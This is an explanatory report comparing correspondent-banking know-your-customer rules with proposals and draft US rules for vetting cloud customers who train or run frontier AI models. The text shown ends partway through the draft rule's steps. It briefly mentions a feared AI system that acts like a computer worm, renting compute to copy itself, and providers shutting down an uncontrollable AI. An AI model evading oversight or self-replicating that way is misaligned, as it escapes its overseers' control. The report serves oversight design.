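# Cloud providers as checkpoints for overseeing who runs frontier AI models

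## How correspondent banking and cloud computing compare

In correspondent banking, one bank (the correspondent) holds an account for another (the respondent), usually abroad, and makes payments on behalf of the respondent and its customers. Large international banks typically act as correspondents for thousands of other banks, according to *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016) from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets global standards against money laundering. Governments have used that position to turn correspondent banks into checkpoints. A correspondent must establish who its respondent is, who owns it and what it wants the account for, a duty known as know-your-customer (KYC), and must then monitor the payments that follow.

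Researchers and governments have proposed a similar duty for cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, or compute. Training or running a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of AI capability at the time, takes very large amounts of compute, and many developers rent it because data centres are so expensive to build. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) directly compares cloud providers to banks. One cloud provider serves several AI companies, and it can use their compute usage to identify the few customers that need closer scrutiny. Far fewer cloud providers can host frontier AI than there are banks in the world, which should make the providers easier to regulate.

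Whether the duty would work in cloud computing depends largely on who knows whom in each system. This is easiest to see by following one payment, and then one computing job, from end to end.

### A payment from an island bank

Suppose a shopkeeper in a small Pacific island state owes 5,000 US dollars to a supplier in Ohio. Her local bank has no branch in the United States, but it holds a dollar account with a large bank in New York. That may be its only such account. K4D's *The Trend Of "De-Risking" In International Finance*, a literature review on small island states, found that their banks sometimes have only one correspondent in a major economy, or none. The supplier's bank in Ohio also has an account with the New York bank. The payment then follows the sequence that the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a committee of central banks, set out in *Correspondent banking*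 (2016).

1. The island bank debits the shopkeeper's account. It also adjusts its "mirror account", the record it keeps of its own dollars in New York.
2. It sends a payment message to the New York bank.
3. The New York bank debits the island bank's account by 5,000 dollars and credits the Ohio bank's account by the same amount.
4. It sends a message on to the Ohio bank.
5. The Ohio bank adjusts its own mirror account and credits the supplier.

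If the Ohio bank had no account in New York, the New York bank would pay it through an American payment system. Either way, the transfer consists of messages and bookkeeping, including changes to balances at the New York bank, and no dollars cross the Pacific.

Each bank in the chain knows little beyond its neighbours. The island bank has the shopkeeper's papers on file. The New York bank has vetted the island bank, including its beneficial owners, the people or companies that ultimately own or control it. It has only the information about the shopkeeper in the payment message, and FATF does not require it to vet the island bank's customers individually. If a payment looks odd, the New York bank asks the island bank about it, but in practice this happens after the payment has gone through. CPMI acknowledges that these checks can yield little, since the correspondent bank has no contact with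 the customers, who normally live abroad, and may struggle to satisfy itself that a given payment is legitimate. It also gets only a partial view of a customer who works through several companies or banks.

A savings bank on a neighbouring island might have no New York account and send its customers' dollar payments through the first island bank. The New York bank then handles payments for a bank it may never have examined. This is a nested relationship, in which a customer passes the service on to others whom the original provider has not vetted. It is lawful, but FATF expects the respondent to disclose it and the correspondent to look out for undisclosed nested relationships. A payable-through account goes further by letting the respondent's customers use the New York account directly, for example to write cheques. In that case the correspondent does need procedures for identifying the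 person using the account.

### A workload through the layers of the cloud

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) places chip makers far upstream in the AI industry, cloud providers between the hardware and the model developers, and application builders and users further down. The data centre in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, illustrates most of these layers. Nvidia makes the chips. Crusoe, an infrastructure company, built the site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The technology writer M.G. Siegler, quoting The Information, writes that an asset manager and an investment fund own part of the site and that Oracle, the cloud provider, has agreed to lease it for fifteen years. Oracle owns the chips and rents them to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the hardware has a capital cost of 31.2 billion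 dollars and the computing power of about a million H100s, an older Nvidia chip used as a unit of measure.

Suppose a clerk at an insurance firm pastes a contract into an office program and asks for a summary. The company that sells the program has no model of its own, so it pays for access to one from OpenAI, whose systems process the text at Abilene. The insurance firm is the software company's customer, the software company is OpenAI's customer, and OpenAI is Oracle's customer. Oracle can have records of how long its chips worked and what it charged for them, but without access to OpenAI's code and data it cannot tell what kind of text was processed, and it has no reason to have heard of the insurance firm. Nvidia is even further removed, since its customer is whoever bought the chips.

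Abilene has no reseller, but other deals do. In June 2025, *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI* (Reuters, 2025) cited sources who said that CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out Nvidia chips, would supply capacity to Google's cloud unit, which would resell it to OpenAI. CoreWeave's customer is then Google, and OpenAI's relationship to CoreWeave is roughly that of the shopkeeper to the New York bank. Everyone in that chain knew who would use the chips. If the reseller and its customers were obscure, the first provider would face the same difficulty as a correspondent bank with an undisclosed nested bank.

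A cloud provider has a continuing relationship with its customer, can notice when the customer's use changes, and can cut the customer off. FATF defines correspondent banking by the same feature, its "on-going, repetitive nature", and excludes one-off transactions. Selling a chip is a single event, so the chip maker is a weaker checkpoint in this respect, even though chip supply is more concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, puts one firm's share of the supply of AI chips at about 86 per cent and the three largest cloud companies' combined share of cloud infrastructure at 63 per cent.

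Cen and colleagues found that firms often operate at more than one layer, for instance by renting out compute while also training models and selling applications. Their map covers about 9,700 organisations and draws on more than 13,000 public documents, but it omits private deals. A regulator therefore could not rely on public information to find nested relationships in the cloud.

### Four ways to run a frontier model

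People speak loosely of "running" a frontier model, and the phrase covers four activities that put the cloud provider in quite different positions.

A developer may first train a model, which occupies thousands or tens of thousands of chips. Laws tend to single out the largest runs with a training threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies. A common threshold is 10^26 operations. By Epoch AI's figures, the chips at Abilene have a theoretical peak of about 2 × 10^21 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At that rate they would reach the threshold in around fourteen hours, but real training runs take longer because they achieve only part of the peak. KYC fits training best. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might oversee models in use, observes that vetting for training typically concerns large, identifiable customers who commit to long-running jobs.

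Once a developer has trained a model, it may host it on rented chips to answer requests from its own users. The provider's customer is still the same company, and vetting it once may be enough for both training and hosting. But the provider has no dealings with the users, who are its customer's customers and may number in the millions.

Users, like the software company in the example, rent someone else's model through an interface, sending requests and receiving answers without controlling any chips. Heim and colleagues exclude such ready-made models from their definition of compute provision. The natural checkpoint for these users is whoever serves the model, either the developer or a cloud provider that offers it on its own platform. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, describes two separate schemes, one in which cloud providers vet developers and one in which AI companies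 vet users. The second must handle what *Beyond Training* describes as a high volume of small requests, many of them generated by software, but the company that serves the model can inspect their content. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests an automated system that would keep and examine logs only when a precise filter had flagged a particular kind of misuse.

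The last possibility is to download an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody with enough compute can run, and install it on rented chips. No developer controls access to the model, so nobody vets the user unless the cloud provider does. The provider may not be able to tell what is running on the hardware it rents out. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* says that monitoring these customers' content might have to wait for advances in confidential computing, which are techniques for processing data without letting the machine's owner read it. *Beyond Training* also reports a more radical argument, that highly capable open-weight models make the cloud chokepoint partly obsolete because running them does not depend on a small number of providers.

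### What corresponds to what

| Correspondent banking | Cloud computing | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondent bank (the New York bank) | Cloud provider (Oracle at Abilene) | Well: both sell a continuing service and can withdraw it |
| Respondent bank (the island bank) | Model developer, or reseller of compute | Partly: the bank has a licence and a supervisor, most developers have neither |
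| Beneficial owner of the respondent bank | Beneficial owner of the developer or reseller | Well: both are questions of company ownership |
| Respondent's customer (the shopkeeper) | User of the model, or the reseller's customer | Well: the first provider has no direct dealings with either |
| Payment | Workload | Poorly: a payment has a sender, a recipient and a sum, while a workload may last seconds or months and need not reveal its purpose |
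| Payment message | Bills and usage records | Poorly: each provider keeps its own, and no standard record travels with the workload |
| Nested relationship | Resold compute, or model access sold on inside another product | Well |
| Payable-through account | Reseller's customer who operates the provider's machines directly | Fairly well |
| No close equivalent | Developer that owns its data centres | No match |

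Of the three mismatches that matter most, the payment message is the most technical. Banks send one another messages with fixed fields. Swift, the main network for these messages, completed its move to the current format on 22 November 2025 (Swift, *Global financial community completes switch to ISO 20022*, 2025). FATF (2025) adopted a revised standard, to take effect by the end of 2030, that calls for name, address and date of birth on cross-border payments between individuals above 1,000 dollars or euros. CGAP's *FATF's Revised Travel Rule* also lists account numbers for both sides, or else a unique transaction reference.

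Banks did not always have this information. Under one common method, the sending bank gave the customer's details directly to the receiving bank and sent the money separately through intermediaries. The older interbank message used for the transfer had no room for those details, so, as CPMI explains, an intermediary could pass on a customer's payment without realising that a customer was involved. A new message type fixed this in 2009. A cloud provider today is in a similar position to those intermediaries. It is told only what its direct customer chooses to say about whose work it is handling and what the work is for.

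Workload classification means working out what kind of computing a customer does, such as training or running a model, without reading the customer's data. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could probably do this from billing records and basic technical data, and could measure how much compute a job had used. Without access to the customer's code and data, providers could not check what data went into a model or whether the developer had run a particular safety test. Banks' knowledge is limited too. CPMI concedes that an intermediary can hardly ever detect a bank that sets out to deceive, whichever type of message the bank uses. Although the message fields can contain false information, they give the correspondent something to check against a sanctions list and give investigators a trail.

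When the New York bank vets the island bank, it is examining a company that a public authority has already licensed and continues to supervise. FATF tells correspondents to consider the quality of that supervision and forbids them to deal with shell banks, which have no real presence in the country that licensed them and belong to no supervised group. A cloud provider assessing an AI developer usually has no supervisor's work to rely on. Governments have begun to impose reporting duties on some developers, but these fall well short of a banking licence. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a study of control over frontier AI, proposes that cloud providers make supervision a condition of supplying compute. It also accepts that such contracts will not restrain unwilling parties, and that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions set out in law.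 Until such laws exist, a provider has to judge a developer's safety practices itself, which cloud companies have not previously needed to do well. Very few customers work at the frontier, however, so a provider could study each of them with some care.

An island bank cannot create its own substitute for a dollar account. It can change correspondents or go through another bank, but some bank with access to the dollar system has to agree to serve it. A large AI developer, by contrast, can buy chips and build its own data centre, and some have. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) names this as the main limit on using providers' records for oversight. The records do not cover hardware that a developer runs on its own premises, and nobody adds them up across providers. The same problem arises at companies that both rent out compute and train models, because they would be vetting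 themselves. Heim and colleagues want the rules to apply to internal use too, so that a company cannot avoid them by saying it is not a customer. That is sensible, but it changes the nature of the scheme, since a correspondent bank is useful as a checkpoint partly because it is a separate company from the one it examines.

### De-risking and oversight gaps

A checkpoint run by private companies can fail by refusing too many customers. FATF uses "de-risking" to mean that a bank ends or limits its dealings with a whole country or type of customer to avoid risk instead of managing it. The New York bank would be de-risking if it closed the accounts of every bank in the region because none of them earns it enough to pay for the review. The shopkeeper would then lose her means of paying Ohio, whatever her own record. The system would be working as intended if the New York bank closed the island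 bank's account after reviewing it and finding its controls poor. Whatever the mix of reasons, the number of active correspondents in the South Pacific fell by about 60 per cent between 2011 and 2022, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific*.

In the cloud, the same failure would mean a provider refusing every developer from a country or region without looking at any of them. The line between obeying a law and de-risking can be fine. A US interim final rule on overseas data centres (the "remote access rule") took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide significant compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China and other listed places. The limit is 12 million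 in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. An H100 has a TPP of a little under 16,000 on Epoch AI's figures, so the limit corresponds to about 760 of them. A provider that keeps Chinese companies below that limit is following the rule, but it is de-risking if it also drops customers in neighbouring countries to avoid the work of tracing who owns them.

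The opposite failure is an oversight gap, in which the bank or provider serving as a checkpoint does not see, or cannot judge, activity it was meant to catch. Some gaps arise because computing never reaches a vetted provider, or reaches one under another customer's name. A developer may also split its work among several providers to stay below the threshold at each, a tactic that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes. In other cases the provider can see the activity but learns little from it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* doubts, for example, that someone using a lot of compute to get dangerous help from a model would necessarily stand out from a provider's other heavy users.

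Regulators cannot simply accept more refused customers in exchange for better oversight, because refusals can also leave them seeing less. FATF objects to de-risking partly because it may push payments into channels with little or no regulation, where they are harder to trace. Heim and colleagues raise a similar concern about compute, that strict rules in one country will send AI work to countries with looser ones. A developer that loses its cloud account can also buy its own chips or take an open-weight model to a provider with looser customer checks.

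## How a correspondent bank vets a respondent bank

The New York bank in the earlier example never meets the shopkeeper, so its main defence against handling criminal money is to examine the island bank. Recommendation 13 of FATF (2012) sets the international standard for that examination, and FATF expects countries to implement it through their own laws. FATF's non-binding 2016 guidance explains how to apply the standard. FATF's published list of changes from 2013 to February 2025 includes none to Recommendation 13, although FATF has revised several related rules. FATF last amended its Recommendations in June 2026, after the period the list covers.

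In the United States, the main duties come from the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks. Section 312 requires banks to examine the foreign banks that hold accounts with them, and section 313 forbids accounts for shell banks. Section 319(b) lets the authorities get records quickly and force banks to close accounts. Under section 311, the Treasury can order extra measures against a foreign country or bank that it considers a serious money-laundering threat. The Wolfsberg Group, an industry association of 12 global banks, has also produced a common questionnaire.

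### Examining the island bank

The New York bank first establishes who the island bank is. It can ask the island bank for the facts, but FATF expects it to check them against independent sources such as company registers and lists of licensed banks. It has to identify the beneficial owners, take reasonable steps to verify their identities, and understand who controls the island bank. It must also satisfy itself that the island bank is not a shell. For FATF, physical presence means "meaningful mind and management" in the country, so a local agent or a few junior staff do not count. Section 313 extends the ban to indirect use. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Correspondent accounts for foreign "Shell" banks*, a US bank must take reasonable steps to ensure that no shell bank is using the account through someone else.

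Next the New York bank finds out which customers the island bank will serve through the account, how many payments it expects to send and of what size, and whether other banks will use the account too. The Wolfsberg Group's *Financial Crime Principles for Correspondent Banking 2022* (2022) advise the correspondent to write these expectations down, consider whether they are reasonable, and review them throughout the relationship. Without them, the correspondent would have little basis for calling a later payment unusual.

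The correspondent then looks at the island bank's reputation and supervisor, including whether and when any authority has investigated or penalised the bank. Court databases, newspapers, annual reports and FATF's assessments of countries can all help. Under the Wolfsberg Group's principles, a correspondent may take some reassurance from a respondent being supervised by a well-regarded national regulator, but should not rely on that alone.

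The hardest part is judging the island bank's own controls. FATF expects the correspondent to review the respondent's systems for vetting customers and spotting suspicious payments, and to confirm that an independent auditor tests them. If the risk is higher, the New York bank may read the audit, interview the compliance officers or visit. The Wolfsberg principles are firmer about visits, advising the correspondent to send someone to the respondent's premises before the relationship starts or reasonably soon afterwards, unless other measures are enough.

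All this feeds into a risk rating. FATF declined to publish a definitive list of high-risk relationships, since it feared that banks would tick boxes and drop whoever matched. US rules are more specific. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, lists the factors that a bank must weigh under section 312:

- the foreign bank's business and the markets it serves
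- the type, purpose and expected activity of the account
- the nature and length of the relationship
- the supervision and money-laundering rules of the country that licensed the bank and, where information is available, of the countries where its corporate owners are based
- the bank's own record on money laundering

US banks must run enhanced checks on any foreign bank with an offshore licence, which bars it from serving local people or dealing in the local currency. They must do the same for banks licensed by countries that the Treasury or an international body has singled out over money laundering. If such a bank's shares do not trade publicly, the US bank must identify every owner with 10 per cent or more. The rules count relatives, including first cousins and parents-in-law, as one owner, which makes it harder to hide a large stake by dividing it among them.

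An ordinary island bank with a domestic licence may fall outside these categories, but FATF's guidance still rules out simplified checks for any cross-border account that carries payments for the respondent's customers. In February 2025, FATF revised Recommendation 1 to require countries to allow and encourage simpler measures where risks are lower (FATF 2025). That may ease the checks on the shopkeeper at her own bank, but it seems to do little to ease the checks the island bank faces in New York.

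Senior management must approve every new cross-border relationship. Recommendation 13 also calls for a clear understanding of each bank's responsibilities, and FATF suggests a written agreement. The agreement can specify who may use the account and when the correspondent may end the relationship, limit the volume or type of payments, and set conditions for answering questions about particular payments.

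### The shared questionnaire

A common form saves the island bank from having to answer a different set of questions from each large bank it approaches. The current version, the Wolfsberg Group's *Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire (CBDDQ) V1.4* (2023), has 132 numbered questions in 14 sections. According to the Wolfsberg Group's *CBDDQ/FCCQ FAQs V3.0*, the group built the form from its members' questionnaires, released it in 2017 and has since retired every version before 1.4. A respondent can send the completed form to each correspondent or place it in a KYC utility, a shared database of due diligence documents.

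The questions cover far more than names and addresses, as a few examples show.

| Subject | What the respondent must state |
|---|---|
| Ownership | If the bank is privately owned, who holds 10 per cent or more; what share of its capital is in bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate |
| Foreign customers | Whether non-residents account for 10 per cent or more of its customers or over 10 per cent of its revenue, and their top five countries |
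| Nested relationships | Whether it lets its bank clients pass the service on, and whether it has procedures for finding out when they do |
| Compliance staff | How many work on the subject full time |
| Monitoring | Whether people or software watch payments, and when the bank last calibrated the software |
| Sanctions | How many business days it takes to load an updated list |

Most answers are a yes, a no or a choice from a menu. For example, the Spanish bank BBVA filled in a copy for its London branch, putting the branch's workforce at 201 to 500 and its full-time compliance staff at 1 to 10. A correspondent can learn the compliance team's size from this, but nothing about its quality. The respondent's head of correspondent banking and a senior anti-money-laundering officer must both sign a declaration that the answers are complete and correct to their "honest belief", and the bank commits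 to updating them at least every eighteen months.

The form is therefore only as reliable as the people who complete it. The Wolfsberg Group presents it as a baseline for discussion between the two banks, and in its 2022 principles advises correspondents to check whether a respondent's controls work in practice as the respondent described them. Abracam, Brazil's foreign exchange association, has proposed that independent auditors validate local institutions' answers, and the Wolfsberg Group welcomed the idea. If auditors did this elsewhere, one audit of a respondent's answers could serve every correspondent that reads them.

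### Monitoring, reporting and closing the account

Suppose the island bank told the New York bank that it mainly served local shops and would send about two million dollars a month. Months later, a new customer, a trading company, starts sending large round sums to a country the island does little business with. The New York bank's software flags the payments because they don't fit the expected pattern.

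An analyst looks at the payments and, if they still seem odd, sends the island bank a request for information. FATF suggests asking how long the company has been a customer, whether the island bank rates it as high risk, who owns it, where its money comes from and how it knows the recipient. A good answer may settle the matter, but a late or vague one raises doubts about the island bank, because it suggests that the bank does not know its customer. The New York bank may then report its suspicion to the authorities and reconsider its relationship with the island bank. It should also check whether its software would catch similar payments.

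In its principles, the Wolfsberg Group describes a feedback loop in which the original examination shapes the monitoring, and the monitoring's findings inform the next review. The frequency of reviews depends on the risk, but events such as bad press or a sharp, unexplained rise in volume should prompt an early one.

FATF's Recommendation 10, its general rule on vetting customers, requires a bank to end a relationship when it cannot manage the risk, but the 2016 guidance urges the bank to consider lesser steps first, such as refusing a payment or restricting a particular product. If bad news emerged about the island bank's owners, for example, the New York bank could limit its services while it investigated. It should explain its concerns to the island bank's senior managers, say what would resolve them, and consider giving notice before closing the account so that the island bank can look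 for another correspondent. US rules also require a bank to have procedures for cases where it cannot complete its checks. FFIEC lists the possible responses as refusing to open the account, suspending transactions, filing a suspicious activity report and closing the account.

In some cases, the US government can force a bank to end a correspondent relationship. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 31, §5318*, a summary of the statute that now contains section 319(b), the Treasury or the Attorney General can issue a written termination notice if the foreign bank neither complies with a subpoena for its records nor contests it in court. The US bank must end the relationship within ten business days of receiving the notice. This gives American investigators leverage over a foreign bank that may have no office in their country. The statute also gives US banks 120 hours to answer certain requests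 from regulators and seven days to answer federal law enforcement.

### The customer's customer

The New York bank has to judge whether the island bank vets its customers well, much as an auditor tests a company's controls without rechecking every invoice. Bankers often describe these duties as "know your customer's customer", a phrase that has caused trouble because it suggests that the New York bank must itself vet everyone with an account on the island. FATF rejected that reading in a public statement in 2015 and again in its 2016 guidance, which says there is "no expectation, intention or requirement" for correspondent banks to do this. FFIEC likewise tells examiners that US regulations contain no general requirement to vet a foreign bank's customers.

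A correspondent bank could hardly vet its respondents' customers itself. With thousands of respondents, it would have to examine millions of people in countries where it has no staff, and repeat work that their own banks had already done. FATF lists confusion over the phrase "know your customer's customer" among the causes of de-risking, because a bank that believes it must do all this has good reason to close the respondent's account instead.

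The boundary is harder to apply in practice than the rule suggests. The correspondent must decide which of many payments warrant a request for information, and a request can lead to questions about a named customer's owners and money. If the correspondent guesses wrong, an investigator may later ask why it did not look harder. FATF acknowledged that even after the 2015 statement, banks still wanted to know what supervisors would expect of them, and it told supervisors to be clear about how they assess banks.

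For payable-through accounts, the correspondent has to do more than identify whoever uses the account. FATF also expects it to be satisfied that the respondent has vetted that person and can provide the file on request. Under Section 311, as reproduced in FFIEC's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, the Treasury can go further and require a US bank to identify each foreign customer who may use such an account, or whose transactions pass through it, and to collect information comparable to what it holds on its US-resident customers. The Treasury can also prohibit correspondent accounts for the target. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 31, §5318A*, before acting it must consult other authorities and weigh, among other things, whether the action would harm US banks or global payments, and it must notify Congress within ten days of acting.

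The New York bank learns about nested banks second-hand, so it relies on the first island bank's judgement of them. FATF expects it to know where the savings bank on the neighbouring island does business and to understand how the first island bank controls the risk. When a foreign bank is under enhanced checks, US rules also call for the correspondent to take reasonable steps to learn about that bank's nested banks, including their identity where appropriate.

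Payment companies that are not banks further complicate vetting. The AMLP Forum, describing newer Wolfsberg guidance on serving these companies, points to bundled cross-border transactions and uneven regulation between countries. When a company combines many customers' transfers into one payment, the bank may see only the total unless the payment message includes each sender's details.

### What the checks depend on

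A correspondent bank could not vet a respondent without the respondent's licence and supervisor. In its principles, the Wolfsberg Group advises correspondents to avoid unlicensed or unregulated banks. Examiners then check the correspondent's work, including its criteria for opening and closing accounts.

A correspondent bank uses the information in payment messages for day-to-day monitoring. FATF's 2025 revision of Recommendation 16 sets out what these messages must contain, clarifies who is responsible for what along the payment chain, and introduces checks to detect misdirected payments, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF consults on guidance to increase payment transparency* (2026). FATF opened a consultation on guidance for applying the revision on 24 June 2026, so some practical details were still unsettled then. Commenting on the proposed revision, the Wolfsberg Group argued that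 payment system operators must share responsibility. It said that if the required information does not fit into a system's messages, the operator should either make room for it or not allow that kind of payment.

Banks report suspicions to their country's financial intelligence unit, a state body that analyses the reports. In the United States, this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Such a unit can connect reports from several banks that each saw only part of a scheme. It is less certain that the reports are useful. The Wolfsberg Group doubts that their growing volume contributes proportionately to the fight against financial crime, although its members have an interest in lighter reporting duties.

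Banks would report less if customers could sue them for it. Title 31 of the U.S. Code (2023) protects a bank and its staff from liability to the customer for reporting a possible crime, and forbids them to tell anyone involved in the transaction about the report. This conflicts somewhat with FATF's advice to discuss concerns openly with the respondent. The New York bank can ask the island bank about the trading company's payments, but it can't reveal that it has filed a report.

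Penalties give banks a reason to vet respondents carefully. For breaches of sections 312 and 313, the U.S. Code sets a civil penalty of at least twice the transaction amount, up to $1 million, and regulators have imposed far larger penalties for wider control failures. Criminals have nonetheless moved money through correspondent accounts, as the Wolfsberg principles acknowledge. A bank that fears a penalty can improve its checks or close an account that earns too little to justify the risk.

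## Proposals and laws for vetting cloud customers

American law requires banks to vet foreign banks before opening accounts for them, but it places no such general duty on cloud providers, such as Oracle when it rents chips to OpenAI. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) contains one of the first detailed designs for such a duty. Egan and Heim addressed it to the US government, which was already working on a broader but shallower version.

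### Egan and Heim's scheme

The scheme would leave most cloud customers alone because its checks begin only above a threshold of total computing operations. Egan and Heim suggested setting the threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of the time. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Only a handful of models would have reached the threshold in 2023. Developers keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold would cover more models every year, and Egan and Heim wanted government and industry to review it regularly. They could raise it as society became better at coping with powerful models, or lower it if better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

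A provider does not always know how much compute a customer will use. Egan and Heim therefore suggest warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, so that the provider can finish its checks in time. A customer that reached the threshold unvetted would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, since most customers use far less compute than a frontier developer does, and anyone ordering thousands of chips normally has to negotiate with a sales team.

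The checks come largely from banking. The provider would collect the customer's proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and lists of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners, it would record names, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. It would verify what it could against public registers. It would also ask in general terms what the compute was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it. Egan and Heim also give a reason for these checks that has no parallel in banking. They worry that an AI system might behave like a computer worm and try to rent compute on which to copy itself, and requiring every customer to be a real legal entity would make this harder.

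After accepting a customer, the provider would watch for usage that did not fit the stated purpose, such as signs of training by a company that had said it would only run finished models. It would also keep records for investigators of which customers it had supplied above the threshold and which it had refused.

Providers would report to the government only those customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, which the government would define. Egan and Heim's suggested warning signs include being on a sanctions list, having an unclear source of funding, and requesting far more compute than the leading models need. They also include links to a country of concern, such as an owner who lives there, a director with a post at one of its research institutions, or large flows of data to or from it.

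The government could order a provider to pause or end service to any customer that broke the scheme's rules. Egan and Heim also wanted export rules to require a licence before a provider could supply above-threshold compute to a company on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations under special export restrictions. They opposed a ban on all Chinese customers because they thought it would take business from American providers and push Chinese developers towards other suppliers. They also argued that a provider that rents out chips can cut a customer off whenever the risk changes.

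Egan and Heim proposed a new unit in the Department of Commerce to run the scheme, along with substantial fines and possibly rewards for whistleblowers. They based the case for fines on banking history. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the US Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Some customers then began "structuring", or splitting up their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold.

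Egan and Heim expect developers to try the same with compute, so they want providers to share information about their customers. Competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals. To address this, Egan and Heim suggest official guidance, new legislation if necessary, and private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

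### Seventy million chip-hours

A provider can check a threshold counted in operations by estimating the operations from its bills. Suppose a training run takes 10^26 operations on H100 chips. An H100 has a TPP of just under 16,000, and dividing that by 16, a bit length often used in training, gives a peak of about 1,000 trillion (10^15) operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume each chip averages 40 per cent of that peak, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

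10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds

2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 7 × 10^7 hours

A single chip would need about 70 million hours, or nearly 8,000 years. A cluster of 100,000 chips would take 29 days, and a cluster of 25,000 would take just under four months. At an illustrative price of two dollars per chip-hour, the developer would pay about 140 million dollars.

Providers charge by the chip-hour, so a customer of this size will appear in their billing records. They do not need to know how efficiently the customer used the chips. Even at 100 per cent of peak, the same run would take about 28 million chip-hours, so a customer billed for fewer could not have completed it. If the threshold were 10^26, Egan and Heim's two warnings would come at 35 million and 56 million chip-hours, again assuming 40 per cent of peak.

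Billed chip-hours can understate or overstate the size of a customer's training run. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve the hours, and if a developer divided its work equally among ten providers, each would see only seven million chip-hours. However, the bill also includes failed experiments and trial runs, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use during development could be two to four times that of the training run. Answering users' requests adds more chip-hours. A provider can therefore use the bill to identify customers big enough to have trained a frontier model, but it needs some form of workload classification, or an honest answer from the customer, to learn whether they did.

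### Four roles for providers

In 2024 Heim, Egan and six other researchers extended the idea beyond vetting. The earlier scheme covered training and left the running of finished models for later work. The 2024 proposal covers both and assigns providers four roles.

As securers, providers would help protect models from theft and sabotage. A thief who copies a model's parameters doesn't need to train one, and an attack on a widely used model could interrupt many services that depend on it.

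As record keepers, cloud providers would hold general information about how much compute each customer used. Officials could use it to look for possible breaches of reporting rules, find out who was responsible for an incident, or learn how a country's compute is distributed.

As verifiers, cloud providers would check customers' identities and some of what customers tell regulators. For example, a provider could confirm that a developer had reported a training run above the legal threshold, or that a model had any licence the law required before the developer deployed it.

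As enforcers, cloud providers would limit or refuse compute to customers who broke the rules. Heim and colleagues include in this role shutting down an AI system that nobody can control. Egan and Heim were worried about such a system acting like a computer worm.

The plan separates record-keeping from reporting to the authorities, because a provider can keep records without routinely sending them to anyone. This distinction matters in the dispute over privacy. The plan also assumes that other rules will govern developers. A provider can withhold compute from an unlicensed developer only if a licensing law exists, and Heim and colleagues present their proposal as a supplement to developer regulation.

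They point out that governments already use other businesses in this way. Airlines keep security plans and passenger records, check identities and deny boarding. Banks do most of these things too, but the securing role has no real equivalent in correspondent banking. The New York bank asks about the island bank's controls but doesn't agree to guard its vault, whereas a cloud provider often physically holds the machines that store its customer's most valuable property.

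### The US rule that Commerce never finished

The US government's first attempt to require vetting of cloud customers was a response to hacking. In 2020 investigators discovered the SolarWinds breach, in which operators linked to Russia had entered government networks partly through cloud services. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Department of Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify their foreign customers. According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), Commerce asked for comments that September, but the effort stalled after industry objected.

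President Biden revived the plan for identity checks with Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI of 30 October 2023. The order also called for providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist in cyberattacks, and to make sure that their foreign resellers checked identities. Until Commerce settled on its own definition, the order set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations on a large, closely connected cluster.

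In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, published a draft rule for both orders, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The draft set no compute threshold for identity checks, so they would have covered any foreign customer of a US provider, even one on a free trial of a small server. The rule, reproduced in full in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, would have required a provider to take the following steps.

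1. Find out whether a new customer and its beneficial owners are American. If they all are, the rule's other requirements do not apply to the account. A beneficial owner is anyone who holds at least 25 per cent of the customer or exercises substantial control over it.
2. Collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verify its identity before opening the account.
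3. Decide when to refuse, restrict or close accounts whose holders it cannot identify.
4. Keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.
5. Make foreign resellers run the same checks, and drop within 30 days any reseller that it knows has not fixed a failing.
6. Certify its procedures to Commerce every year, stating how many foreign customers remain unverified.

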